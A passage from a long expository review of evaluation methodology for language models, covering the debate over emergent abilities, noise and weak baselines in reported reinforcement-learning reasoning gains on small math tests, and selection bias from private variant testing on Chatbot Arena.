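Two other points from Berti and colleagues are weaker. The first concerns the survey of BIG-Bench, which treated a case as possibly emergent only if its automatic score exceeded 100. This score is the overall gain divided by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. The cutoff does seem too strict, since four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5. However, the 92% figure comes from the list compiled by hand, which did not depend on the cutoff. The second point is that some tasks jump even under BLEU and other partial-credit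 metrics. But partial credit does not make a metric smooth. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues showed BLEU falling sharply after a slight rise in the error rate per token.

Berti and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed more than 5,000 entries from a public leaderboard. Scores did not jump at a particular model size on any of twelve benchmarks. This is evidence against a universal threshold, but it is weaker evidence about any single family of models, because a curve fitted to all the families could be gradual even if each family's scores jumped at a different size.

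### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in performance relative to pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss is a model's average error in predicting the text it is trained on. Size is an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned, since a small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a large one trained on less. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve datasets at regular points during training.

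Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement was not progress at the task. If four options are equally often correct, a model that ignores the question and always puts all its confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that ignores the question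 and gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at answering. A model's score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because it has stopped being confident for no reason, and learning to answer questions shows up below 0.75.

They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had smoothed with the Brier score. They calculate what guessing would score on each of the four tasks shown and conclude that only the largest model beat it. If so, the smooth curve mostly shows improvement from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. This depends on their inference that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, which the low values in the graph make plausible.

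This is strong evidence against the idea that continuous metrics always remove a threshold. It is weaker evidence for a sudden leap, because performance rises gradually once it passes the threshold and exceeds chance. Du and colleagues also tested continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, where a model has to learn the answer format as well as the subject. The loss figure of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so it can't be used to infer another model's abilities from its loss.

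Berti and colleagues summarise a related experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. The models memorised almost nothing from the biographies when either the model size or the biographies' share of the training data was below a threshold. These thresholds also appeared when the results were measured with a continuous loss.

### The same model trained from different seeds

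Most graphs in this debate show one training run per point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when researchers repeat the run with a different seed, which changes the network's starting values and the order of its training data. They suggest that many jumps come from runs that fall into two clusters, successes and failures.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on addition, with 200 seeds at each size. They trained the networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. To make this feasible, they had the networks write the answer backwards, with markers showing which digits belonged together. The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, some runs solved most of the 40-digit sums, others solved few or none, and few fell in between.

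Training one network per size samples a single run from these clusters at each size. If the run at one size fails and the run at the next succeeds, the ability seems to emerge suddenly on the graph. With other seeds, the same sizes can give a fairly straight line. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because the starting values it produces for a small network have no meaningful relation to those for a large one.

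The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. The one real break came when Zhao and colleagues added layers to the network, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. They interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task, though most runs succeeded only with considerably more.

Exact match could have produced these clusters too, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous metric. They took the highest loss on any token in each sum, then averaged these values over all the sums. The runs still formed two clusters. However, this metric resembles exact match in that one badly predicted token is enough to spoil the score for a sum. Zhao and colleagues chose it because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. That reason is sensible, but the choice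 also affects how clearly the clusters stand out.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU they started with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They did this with 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture, although an appendix mentions only 20 for some runs of the larger model.

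When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share of questions exceeded 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level consistently with the 10% mixture. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of general training loss had only one peak.

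The MMLU scores mainly separate models that had relearned the multiple-choice format from models that had not, because a score of 0% means that the model produced no valid answers. The runs shared most of their original training, and no one knows whether full runs of a much larger model would split in the same way.

A grammar experiment is a cleaner example, though it used small networks. Zhao and colleagues trained them to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary. They then tested the networks on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule works. Of the 80 six-layer networks trained with different random seeds on data that favoured the correct rule, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so a researcher who trained only one could have reported either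 result.

Zhao and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to both sides of the debate, but they overstate one point against Schaeffer and colleagues. They treat the 8% of BIG-Bench cases outside the two main metrics as abilities that remain emergent. Those cases came from two other metrics, and nobody has shown that they would still appear emergent under a smooth metric.

### Reporting both kinds of metric, and several seeds

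Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a metric can create a jump, so a jump in exact match alone is no longer good evidence that a model has changed abruptly. Their stronger suggestion, that a better metric makes emergence disappear, has not held up as a general rule, because some thresholds and some differences between runs remain under continuous metrics.

A smooth metric is also a choice, and it may not track success at the task. An answer with nine of ten digits right is no use to someone who needs the correct sum. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem in multiple-choice tasks, where loss fell on both the correct and the incorrect options as models got larger. Accuracy rose only once the two losses diverged.

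Exact match or accuracy shows whether people can rely on a model's answers. A continuous metric can reveal progress before any answers are right, so it is more useful for forecasting what a larger model will do. Researchers who claim that an ability is or is not emergent should therefore report both kinds of metric on the same outputs, which takes little extra work. They should also show the score that guessing would get on each metric, since the argument over the Brier score depended on it, and use enough questions to tell an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. Publishing the outputs lets others try metrics that the original researchers did not think of.

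Repeating the training takes far more computation. Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days to train on 2,048 graphics processors, and training it with ten seeds would have taken ten times as much computation. For models of that size, researchers can at least state that each point is a single run, and repeat the experiment with smaller models or with partial reinitialisation. When they can do several full runs, they should plot each one, because an average of 50% could mean that every run got half the questions right or that half the runs failed completely. None of these steps measures the variation between answers sampled from one finished model, which requires running the test repeatedly.

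## Reported reasoning gains on small mathematics tests

On a test of only 30 questions, the randomness in a model's sampled answers can create or erase a reported gain. This problem became pressing in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason partly through reinforcement learning. In this training, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. Many groups applied the method to small open models and reported large improvements in mathematics.

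Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many of these models under the same conditions. In the original evaluations, developers had sampled between one and 64 answers per question, cut answers off at between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens, and used at least six different harnesses.

### How far each setting moved the score

To measure the variation, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. One was R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate solutions written by R1, and five were versions of it that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 questions from an American high-school competition), AMC 2023 (40 questions from an easier one) and MATH-500 (500 questions). Each model's score was the share of questions it answered correctly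 on the first attempt, averaged over several runs.

Two of the settings control how a model picks its next token. Temperature (T) sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Top-p removes unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the model samples from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, so in this example the third token drops out.

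| What changed | Range tried | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 runs | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME |
| Software | two harnesses | 4.5 points on AIME |

Higher temperatures generally raised peak accuracy but made scores less stable. Hardware also affects scores because processors round numbers slightly differently, and that difference can change one token and then the rest of a solution.

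Some of these figures are uncertain. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but random answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation much above 9. Their own results mostly show 3 to 7 on AIME, so the 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest runs. Part of the hardware effect may also be noise. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of five clusters by about 4 or 5 points. The software comparison used only three runs per model, and one of the two models scored 26.6% in both harnesses.

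Other work has found larger software effects. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a study that changed only the inference engine, the program that runs the model. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, varied by 16.6 points across five engines.

### What thirty questions can show

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that gets 30% of them right in a single run has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 46%.

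That error has two parts, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates. The first comes from the choice of questions: another 30 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder for this model. The second comes from the model's answers to the questions it gets. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

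Rerunning the test raises K, which shrinks only the second part. More questions shrink both.

R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. A single run at that accuracy has a total standard error of 8.3 points. Since variances add, the standard error due to the choice of questions is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points.

| Runs | Error from answers | Error from questions | Total |
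|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Ten runs remove most of the variation that reruns can remove, and 64 runs remove very little more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that someone who cares only about the particular questions on a test can ignore the error from choosing them. The total error has to include it when the claim is that a model has become better at mathematics.

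### Which gains held up

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC tests and three on larger ones. They used one harness and chose the best sampling settings for each model. These are some of their results, as percentages:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
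| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting model | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

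The OpenRS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the re-evaluation, the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they started from. The largest lead, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points, even when only the variation in answers is counted.

DeepScaleR's gain held up, with a lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024, about 3.2 standard errors by the same calculation. Its lead of 8.0 points on AIME 2025 strengthens the result because that test has different questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues call it the only robust improvement on R1-Distill-1.5B, but the difference between it and FastCuRL is small. They describe FastCuRL's gain as modest and possibly overfitted, yet FastCuRL beat DeepScaleR on three of the six tests, and its lead of 4.7 points on AIME 2025 is about 2.3 standard errors.

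They use too strict a test in one of their charts. The improvements fall within the range of the starting model's individual runs, and they take this as a sign that the new models are not significantly better. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's lead still looks real, even though its average lies within two standard deviations of the starting model's single-run scores.

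Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning overfits, because the trained models do worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. This is weak evidence for DeepScaleR, because its score fell by 6.7 points while the starting model's fell by 6.4, so the newer exam was probably harder. The evidence is stronger for Oat-Zero-7B, which gained 7.3 points over its starting model on the 2024 exam but only 0.1 on the 2025 one. Qwen2.5-Math was released between the two exams, so its training data could have included the first but not the second. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) cites such contamination as a reason to distrust gains of this kind. The most surprising gains appeared mainly with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, and seldom with other models such as Llama.

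Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, did better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker-7B gained about 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025. These gains don't show which method is better, because OpenThinker learned from solutions written by R1, a far stronger model, while reinforcement learning mostly works with a model's own attempts. R1-Distill-1.5B had also learned from R1 before it was trained with reinforcement learning, so it had less left to gain. Reinforcement learning sometimes helped models with other starting points. Oat-Zero-7B gained 15 points on MATH-500, a test large enough that the gain is unlikely to be noise.

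### Starting models scored too low

A gain is a difference between two scores, so it can be wrong even if the new model's score is accurate. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting models' scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. (Prabhu worked on both studies.) In most of the papers the starting model's score was too low, and in several the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated starting model.

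The best-known of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly at mathematics even when the rewards were random. It put the starting model at about 49% on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Two other papers had found 64.8% and 63.6%. Starting from 64.3% shrinks every gain by about 15 points:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% |
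|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The required format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

The last row suggests that answer formatting distorted the results. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer in an unexpected format gets no credit. Training can recover that credit without improving the model's mathematics, and so can a better prompt or a more tolerant answer extractor.

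Another of the seven papers describes training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single example. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the paper's reported MATH-500 scores as 36.0% before training and 73.6% after. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from about 38 points to 22.

A reader of the post pointed out that the corrected figures combine a starting score from one harness with a trained score from another. The better harness might have raised both scores by 15 points, which would leave the original gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both models in the same way would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They accepted the milder conclusion that the papers provided too little evidence for their claims. The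 right-hand column of the table is therefore an estimate of the gain, which nobody has measured directly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) later described the check as an attempted replication in which the improvements failed to appear. That goes too far, since Chandak and colleagues only compared published scores.

Low baselines are common elsewhere too. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the standard methods performed.

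### How unequal tuning produces a gain

Suppose researchers try several prompts and temperatures for their new model but run the starting model once with default settings. The gain they report is then the sum of two parts:

reported gain = (new model, tuned − starting model, tuned) + (starting model, tuned − starting model, untuned)

Only the first part is an improvement due to training, since better elicitation would have added the second to the starting model without any training. This is nerfing, even if the researchers did not intend it.

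The second part can be large. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with answers limited to 256 tokens, 59% of answers were cut off and accuracy was 51.6%. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased accuracy to 92.0%. If training only taught a model to write shorter solutions, a test with the lower limit would therefore show a large gain. Applying three different answer-extraction rules to identical outputs also gave scores ranging from 54.6% to 90.4%.

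Unequal tuning creates a false gain even if no setting is better than another. For example, R1-Distill-1.5B's AIME score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If researchers run the model once at each of ten equally good temperatures, the best score will average about 7.4 points above the true mean. If the baseline gets only one run, a useless training method tuned this way will appear to add about 7.4 points on average. Averaging ten runs at each temperature reduces this selection bias to about 2.3 points.

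### Better error bars

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times and reporting both the average and the standard deviation. This accounts for variation in the answers between runs. Scores also depend on which questions are in the test, so researchers can add questions or compare models question by question.

For such a paired comparison, they subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error from those differences. A hard question lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives the saving as a third, but the formula gives a half.)

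Wang shows how much pairing and averaging can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points for p < 0.05. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4, which greatly increases statistical power without adding questions.

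Repeated runs do less to make a single model's score more precise. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed every time or failed every time. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The study used a fairly low temperature of 0.3. At a higher temperature, results would probably vary more between runs, and rerunning would narrow the interval more.

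Treating repeated answers as independent can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten runs of the 30 AIME questions give 300 answers, and on that assumption R1-Distill-1.5B has a standard error of 2.6 points. The true figure is 6.9 points for mathematics questions of this kind, or 1.5 for these 30 questions alone. Zhou and colleagues found that such standard errors were off by about a factor of two in each direction. With suitable intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

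Clustered standard errors solve this problem by accounting for scores that tend to rise and fall together. They also matter when a test has several questions about one passage or repeats a question in several languages. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages.

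Even these formulas fail on very small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of up to 100 questions and found that the usual intervals, clustered or not, were too narrow. In the most extreme case, a model that gets none of 30 questions right has a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to about 11% for the same result.

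Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise between runs. Doing so changes the model being tested, and it can replace variation that repeated runs would average out with variation that they can't. At a normal temperature, a model might get one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero, it might always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeated runs would then agree, but the score would depend more on which questions were chosen.

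### One setting for all models, or the best for each

Testing every model with the same prompt and temperature can still favor some models, because a setting that suits one may not suit another. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their usual chat format, while other researchers had reported that untuned Qwen2.5-Math models might do better without it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), reinforcement learning more than doubled a small model's accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely helped when the prompt contained only the question. Researchers could choose either prompt as the standard for all models, and their choice would largely determine whether the training seemed to work.

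Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests. This is fairer to the models than a shared setting, but it lets researchers choose how many settings to try and which questions to try them on. Their temperature experiments used three of the six tests that appear in their final comparison, so if they chose the settings from those experiments, some selection bias remains.

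Researchers can reduce this problem by trying the same number of settings for every model, choosing among them on separate questions (such as older AIME exams), and publishing all the scores. They can also report results with both a shared setting and each model's best one. If a method wins under both, the choice of setting hardly affects the conclusion. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also calls for equal computing budgets, since more attempts or longer answers give a model an advantage.

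### What researchers have found since

The 2025 re-evaluations covered small open models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They showed that particular papers had overstated their gains, but they did not show that reinforcement learning fails in general. Several later studies with better controls have found real improvements.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on 120 AIME questions from four years, with 16 answers to each. The gain ranged from about 5 to 13 points and appeared in every year, so it did not depend on a single favourable set of questions. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a carefully tuned form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its own correct answers. Reinforcement learning scored 8 to 11 points higher, although the researchers added some of the comparisons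 after seeing the first results and labelled them as such.

Some papers now routinely report repeated runs. *TGRL* (2026) repeated its AIME tests with five seeds and 16 answers per question, and its gains of 3.0 to 6.9 points held. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question and still found a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points between seeds on AIME, so it treats differences of a point or less as noise. Neither result accounts for the error from testing on only 30 questions.

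Repeating the training has exposed other false gains. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a small web-browsing agent's 5.1-point lead disappeared when the researchers trained it with more seeds. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO, a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, using five seeds for each. The best variant gained 4.1 points (p = 0.013). That result would look convincing in a paper about that variant alone, but it is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

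Researchers still disagree about what the genuine gains consist of, and the answer depends partly on the metric. In the data of Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR was nine points better than its starting model on AIME 2024 with one attempt per question, but only 0.2 points better when a question counted as solved if any of ten attempts was right. In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), the trained model scored 28% on a leg-counting task with one attempt, against 4% for its starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against 40%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw a 1-billion-parameter model improve from 58.0% to 61.3% on GSM8K with one attempt, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. In these cases, training mainly made the model more likely to find on its first attempt solutions that it could already find occasionally. That helps someone who wants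 one reliable answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve new kinds of problems.

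## Chatbot Arena: testing many variants and publishing the best

A researcher can inflate a model's score by trying ten temperatures and reporting the best result. A company can do something similar by building ten slightly different versions of a model, testing them all and releasing the one that scores highest. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, let companies run such tests in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that this practice had distorted the ranking, possibly by 50 points or more. Arena's organisers put the effect at about 11 points. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as distortion.

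### From votes to scores

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in May 2023. Visitors to the site type a prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. They vote for the better answer or declare a tie, and then the models' names appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the ranking.

A plain win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β_i and sets the probability that voters prefer it to model j at

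P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them into scores with R = 1000 + 400β / ln 10. On this scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests. A lead of 50 points corresponds to 57%, and a lead of 11 points to less than 52%.

The same formula lets Arena rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time, the odds are about 1.8 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the odds multiply to about 3.2 to 1, so A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if a chain of contests links the two models and voters make similar requests throughout the chain.

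Scores based on few votes are noisy. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's score is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. Arena accounts for this noise by ranking each model according to how many others are clearly better than it.

The organisers also make choices. In May 2026 they began counting votes from ordinary chats that they had turned into contests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. The organisers added a term to the formula to account for each bias. Another team might have left these votes out, which would have changed the scores slightly.

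### Llama 4 and the 27 private variants

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, took second place on Arena. The entry, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the model that people could download. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

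Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. His denial doesn't rule out tuning a model for Arena's voters or picking the best of many variants, because a company can do either without training on test questions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A reader who combined those results would credit one model with the strengths of several. LeCun had recently said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this first-hand.

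To find out how many versions Meta had been testing, Singh and colleagues asked the anonymous models on the site questions such as "Who are you?" They collected about 5,900 contests between January and March 2025 and attributed 27 models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Including a separate leaderboard for models that can read images brought Meta's total to 43. Arena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the scores.

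These counts are approximate, because models do not always name their developer correctly, and the researchers could not identify another 14. They write that Meta tested all 27 in a single month, but their tables date two to February and most of the others to March. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 variants and released one that ranked second.

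Testing 27 variants gave Meta plenty of opportunity to select a favourable result, but it is unclear how much Meta gained from this. The private scores remain unknown outside Meta and Arena, and the variants may have included versions of more than one Llama 4 model.

### The simulation and the live tests

Publishing the best of N variants creates the same selection bias as reporting the best of several temperatures. If one private score falls below x with probability F(x), all N independent scores fall below x with probability F(x)^N. This probability is smaller, so the highest of the N scores is on average above a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot correct for this, because it treats the published model's votes as an ordinary sample.

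To estimate the size of the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated contests between models, using variants with an average score of 1200, and recorded the best score. With 20 variants, the best was about 50 points above the average. (A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text and the appendix both give 50 for 20.) In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker could test several variants while the other company entered only one.

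They also tested the idea on Arena itself, using image-reading models from Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked. In March 2025 they submitted the same model twice without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. They then compared two versions of a larger model that each did slightly better on different benchmarks.

| Models | Lower score | Higher score | Gap | Models ranked between them |
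|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

The figures in brackets show how far the confidence interval extends on either side of each score. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each copy of the smaller model has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between the copies has a standard error of about 15. Chance could therefore easily produce the 17-point gap. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference between the larger models. However, Singh and colleagues describe those two scores as the "extreme ends" of the ones they obtained, so they may have picked the widest gap. A single pair of models is also too little evidence to show how much variants typically differ.

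### Arena's reply

Arena rejected most of the paper's claims. The organisers pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap, so the difference was within the expected noise. Their figures (1069 and 1054) differ slightly from the paper's, but this doesn't affect the argument.

They were right about the noise, but that does not refute the complaint. If identical models can score 17 points apart by chance, a company that submits both and publishes the higher score benefits from luck. Overlap between intervals is also a poor test of whether two models differ. The intervals for the larger pair overlap too, although their scores are more than two standard errors apart.

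The organisers' stronger objection was that the simulated gain depended almost entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the variants to differ, and that this number had no connection to Arena's data. The organisers ran their own simulation with equally good variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model.

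A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model. In the later version of the paper, Singh and colleagues say they did fit the scores with that model, which resolves the technical complaint, but the result still depends on the assumed differences. According to the note, those differences are not a problem, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the organisers wrote that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

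Finally, Arena's organisers denied favouring large companies. They wrote that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. They had also published their policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024.

LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had set out a procedure for testing unreleased models. But in their reply to the paper, the organisers promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which implies that the policy had not made this clear. A small lab could have read the policy and still not realised that a competitor was testing 27 models. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs.

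### Why one side found 11 points and the other 50

Both figures follow from the same calculation with different assumptions. If the variants are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the best of two scores is on average 0.56 standard errors above their true score. This gap grows to 1.54 standard errors for the best of ten and 2.25 for the best of 50. With a standard error of 5 points, the best of 50 equal models should gain about 11 points, as Arena found.

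The formula for evenly matched opponents gives an error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and so a gain of about 14. Ties could explain why Arena's figure is lower. A tie counts as half a win for each side, which makes the results less variable. If a third of votes were ties, the error would fall to about 5.2 points. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for the same case because they use the approximation √(2 ln N), which gives 2.80 for 50 variants instead of 2.25.

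Real differences between variants add to the spread of scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the value that Singh and colleagues use as an example, and the error has a standard deviation of 5, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²), or 20.6. The best of 50 variants would score about 46 points above the average. Most of that gain reflects a real advantage in winning votes, and luck accounts for only 5²/(20² + 5²), or about 6%.

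| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Part of the second gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 31.7 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 41.2 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 2.7 |

Arena was right that a gain of 50 points cannot be mostly noise, but Singh and colleagues were also right that a company with 50 attempts can expect a higher place than an equally capable company with one. Whether that is unfair depends on whether one sees the leaderboard as ranking models or companies. The ranking would mislead someone using it to judge which lab has the better training methods, but someone choosing a chatbot mainly wants to know how good the released model is, however many others its maker discarded.

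The part due to luck fades over time, and it fades faster if Arena drops the earlier votes. Suppose a model gained 11 points by luck over its first 3,000 votes. If Arena keeps those votes, about 5.5 points will remain after another 3,000 votes, and about one point after another 27,000. If Arena drops them, the luck disappears immediately, but the score is noisier until enough new votes arrive. A real advantage remains in either case, as it should if the tested model is the one people can use.

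### When a real advantage misleads

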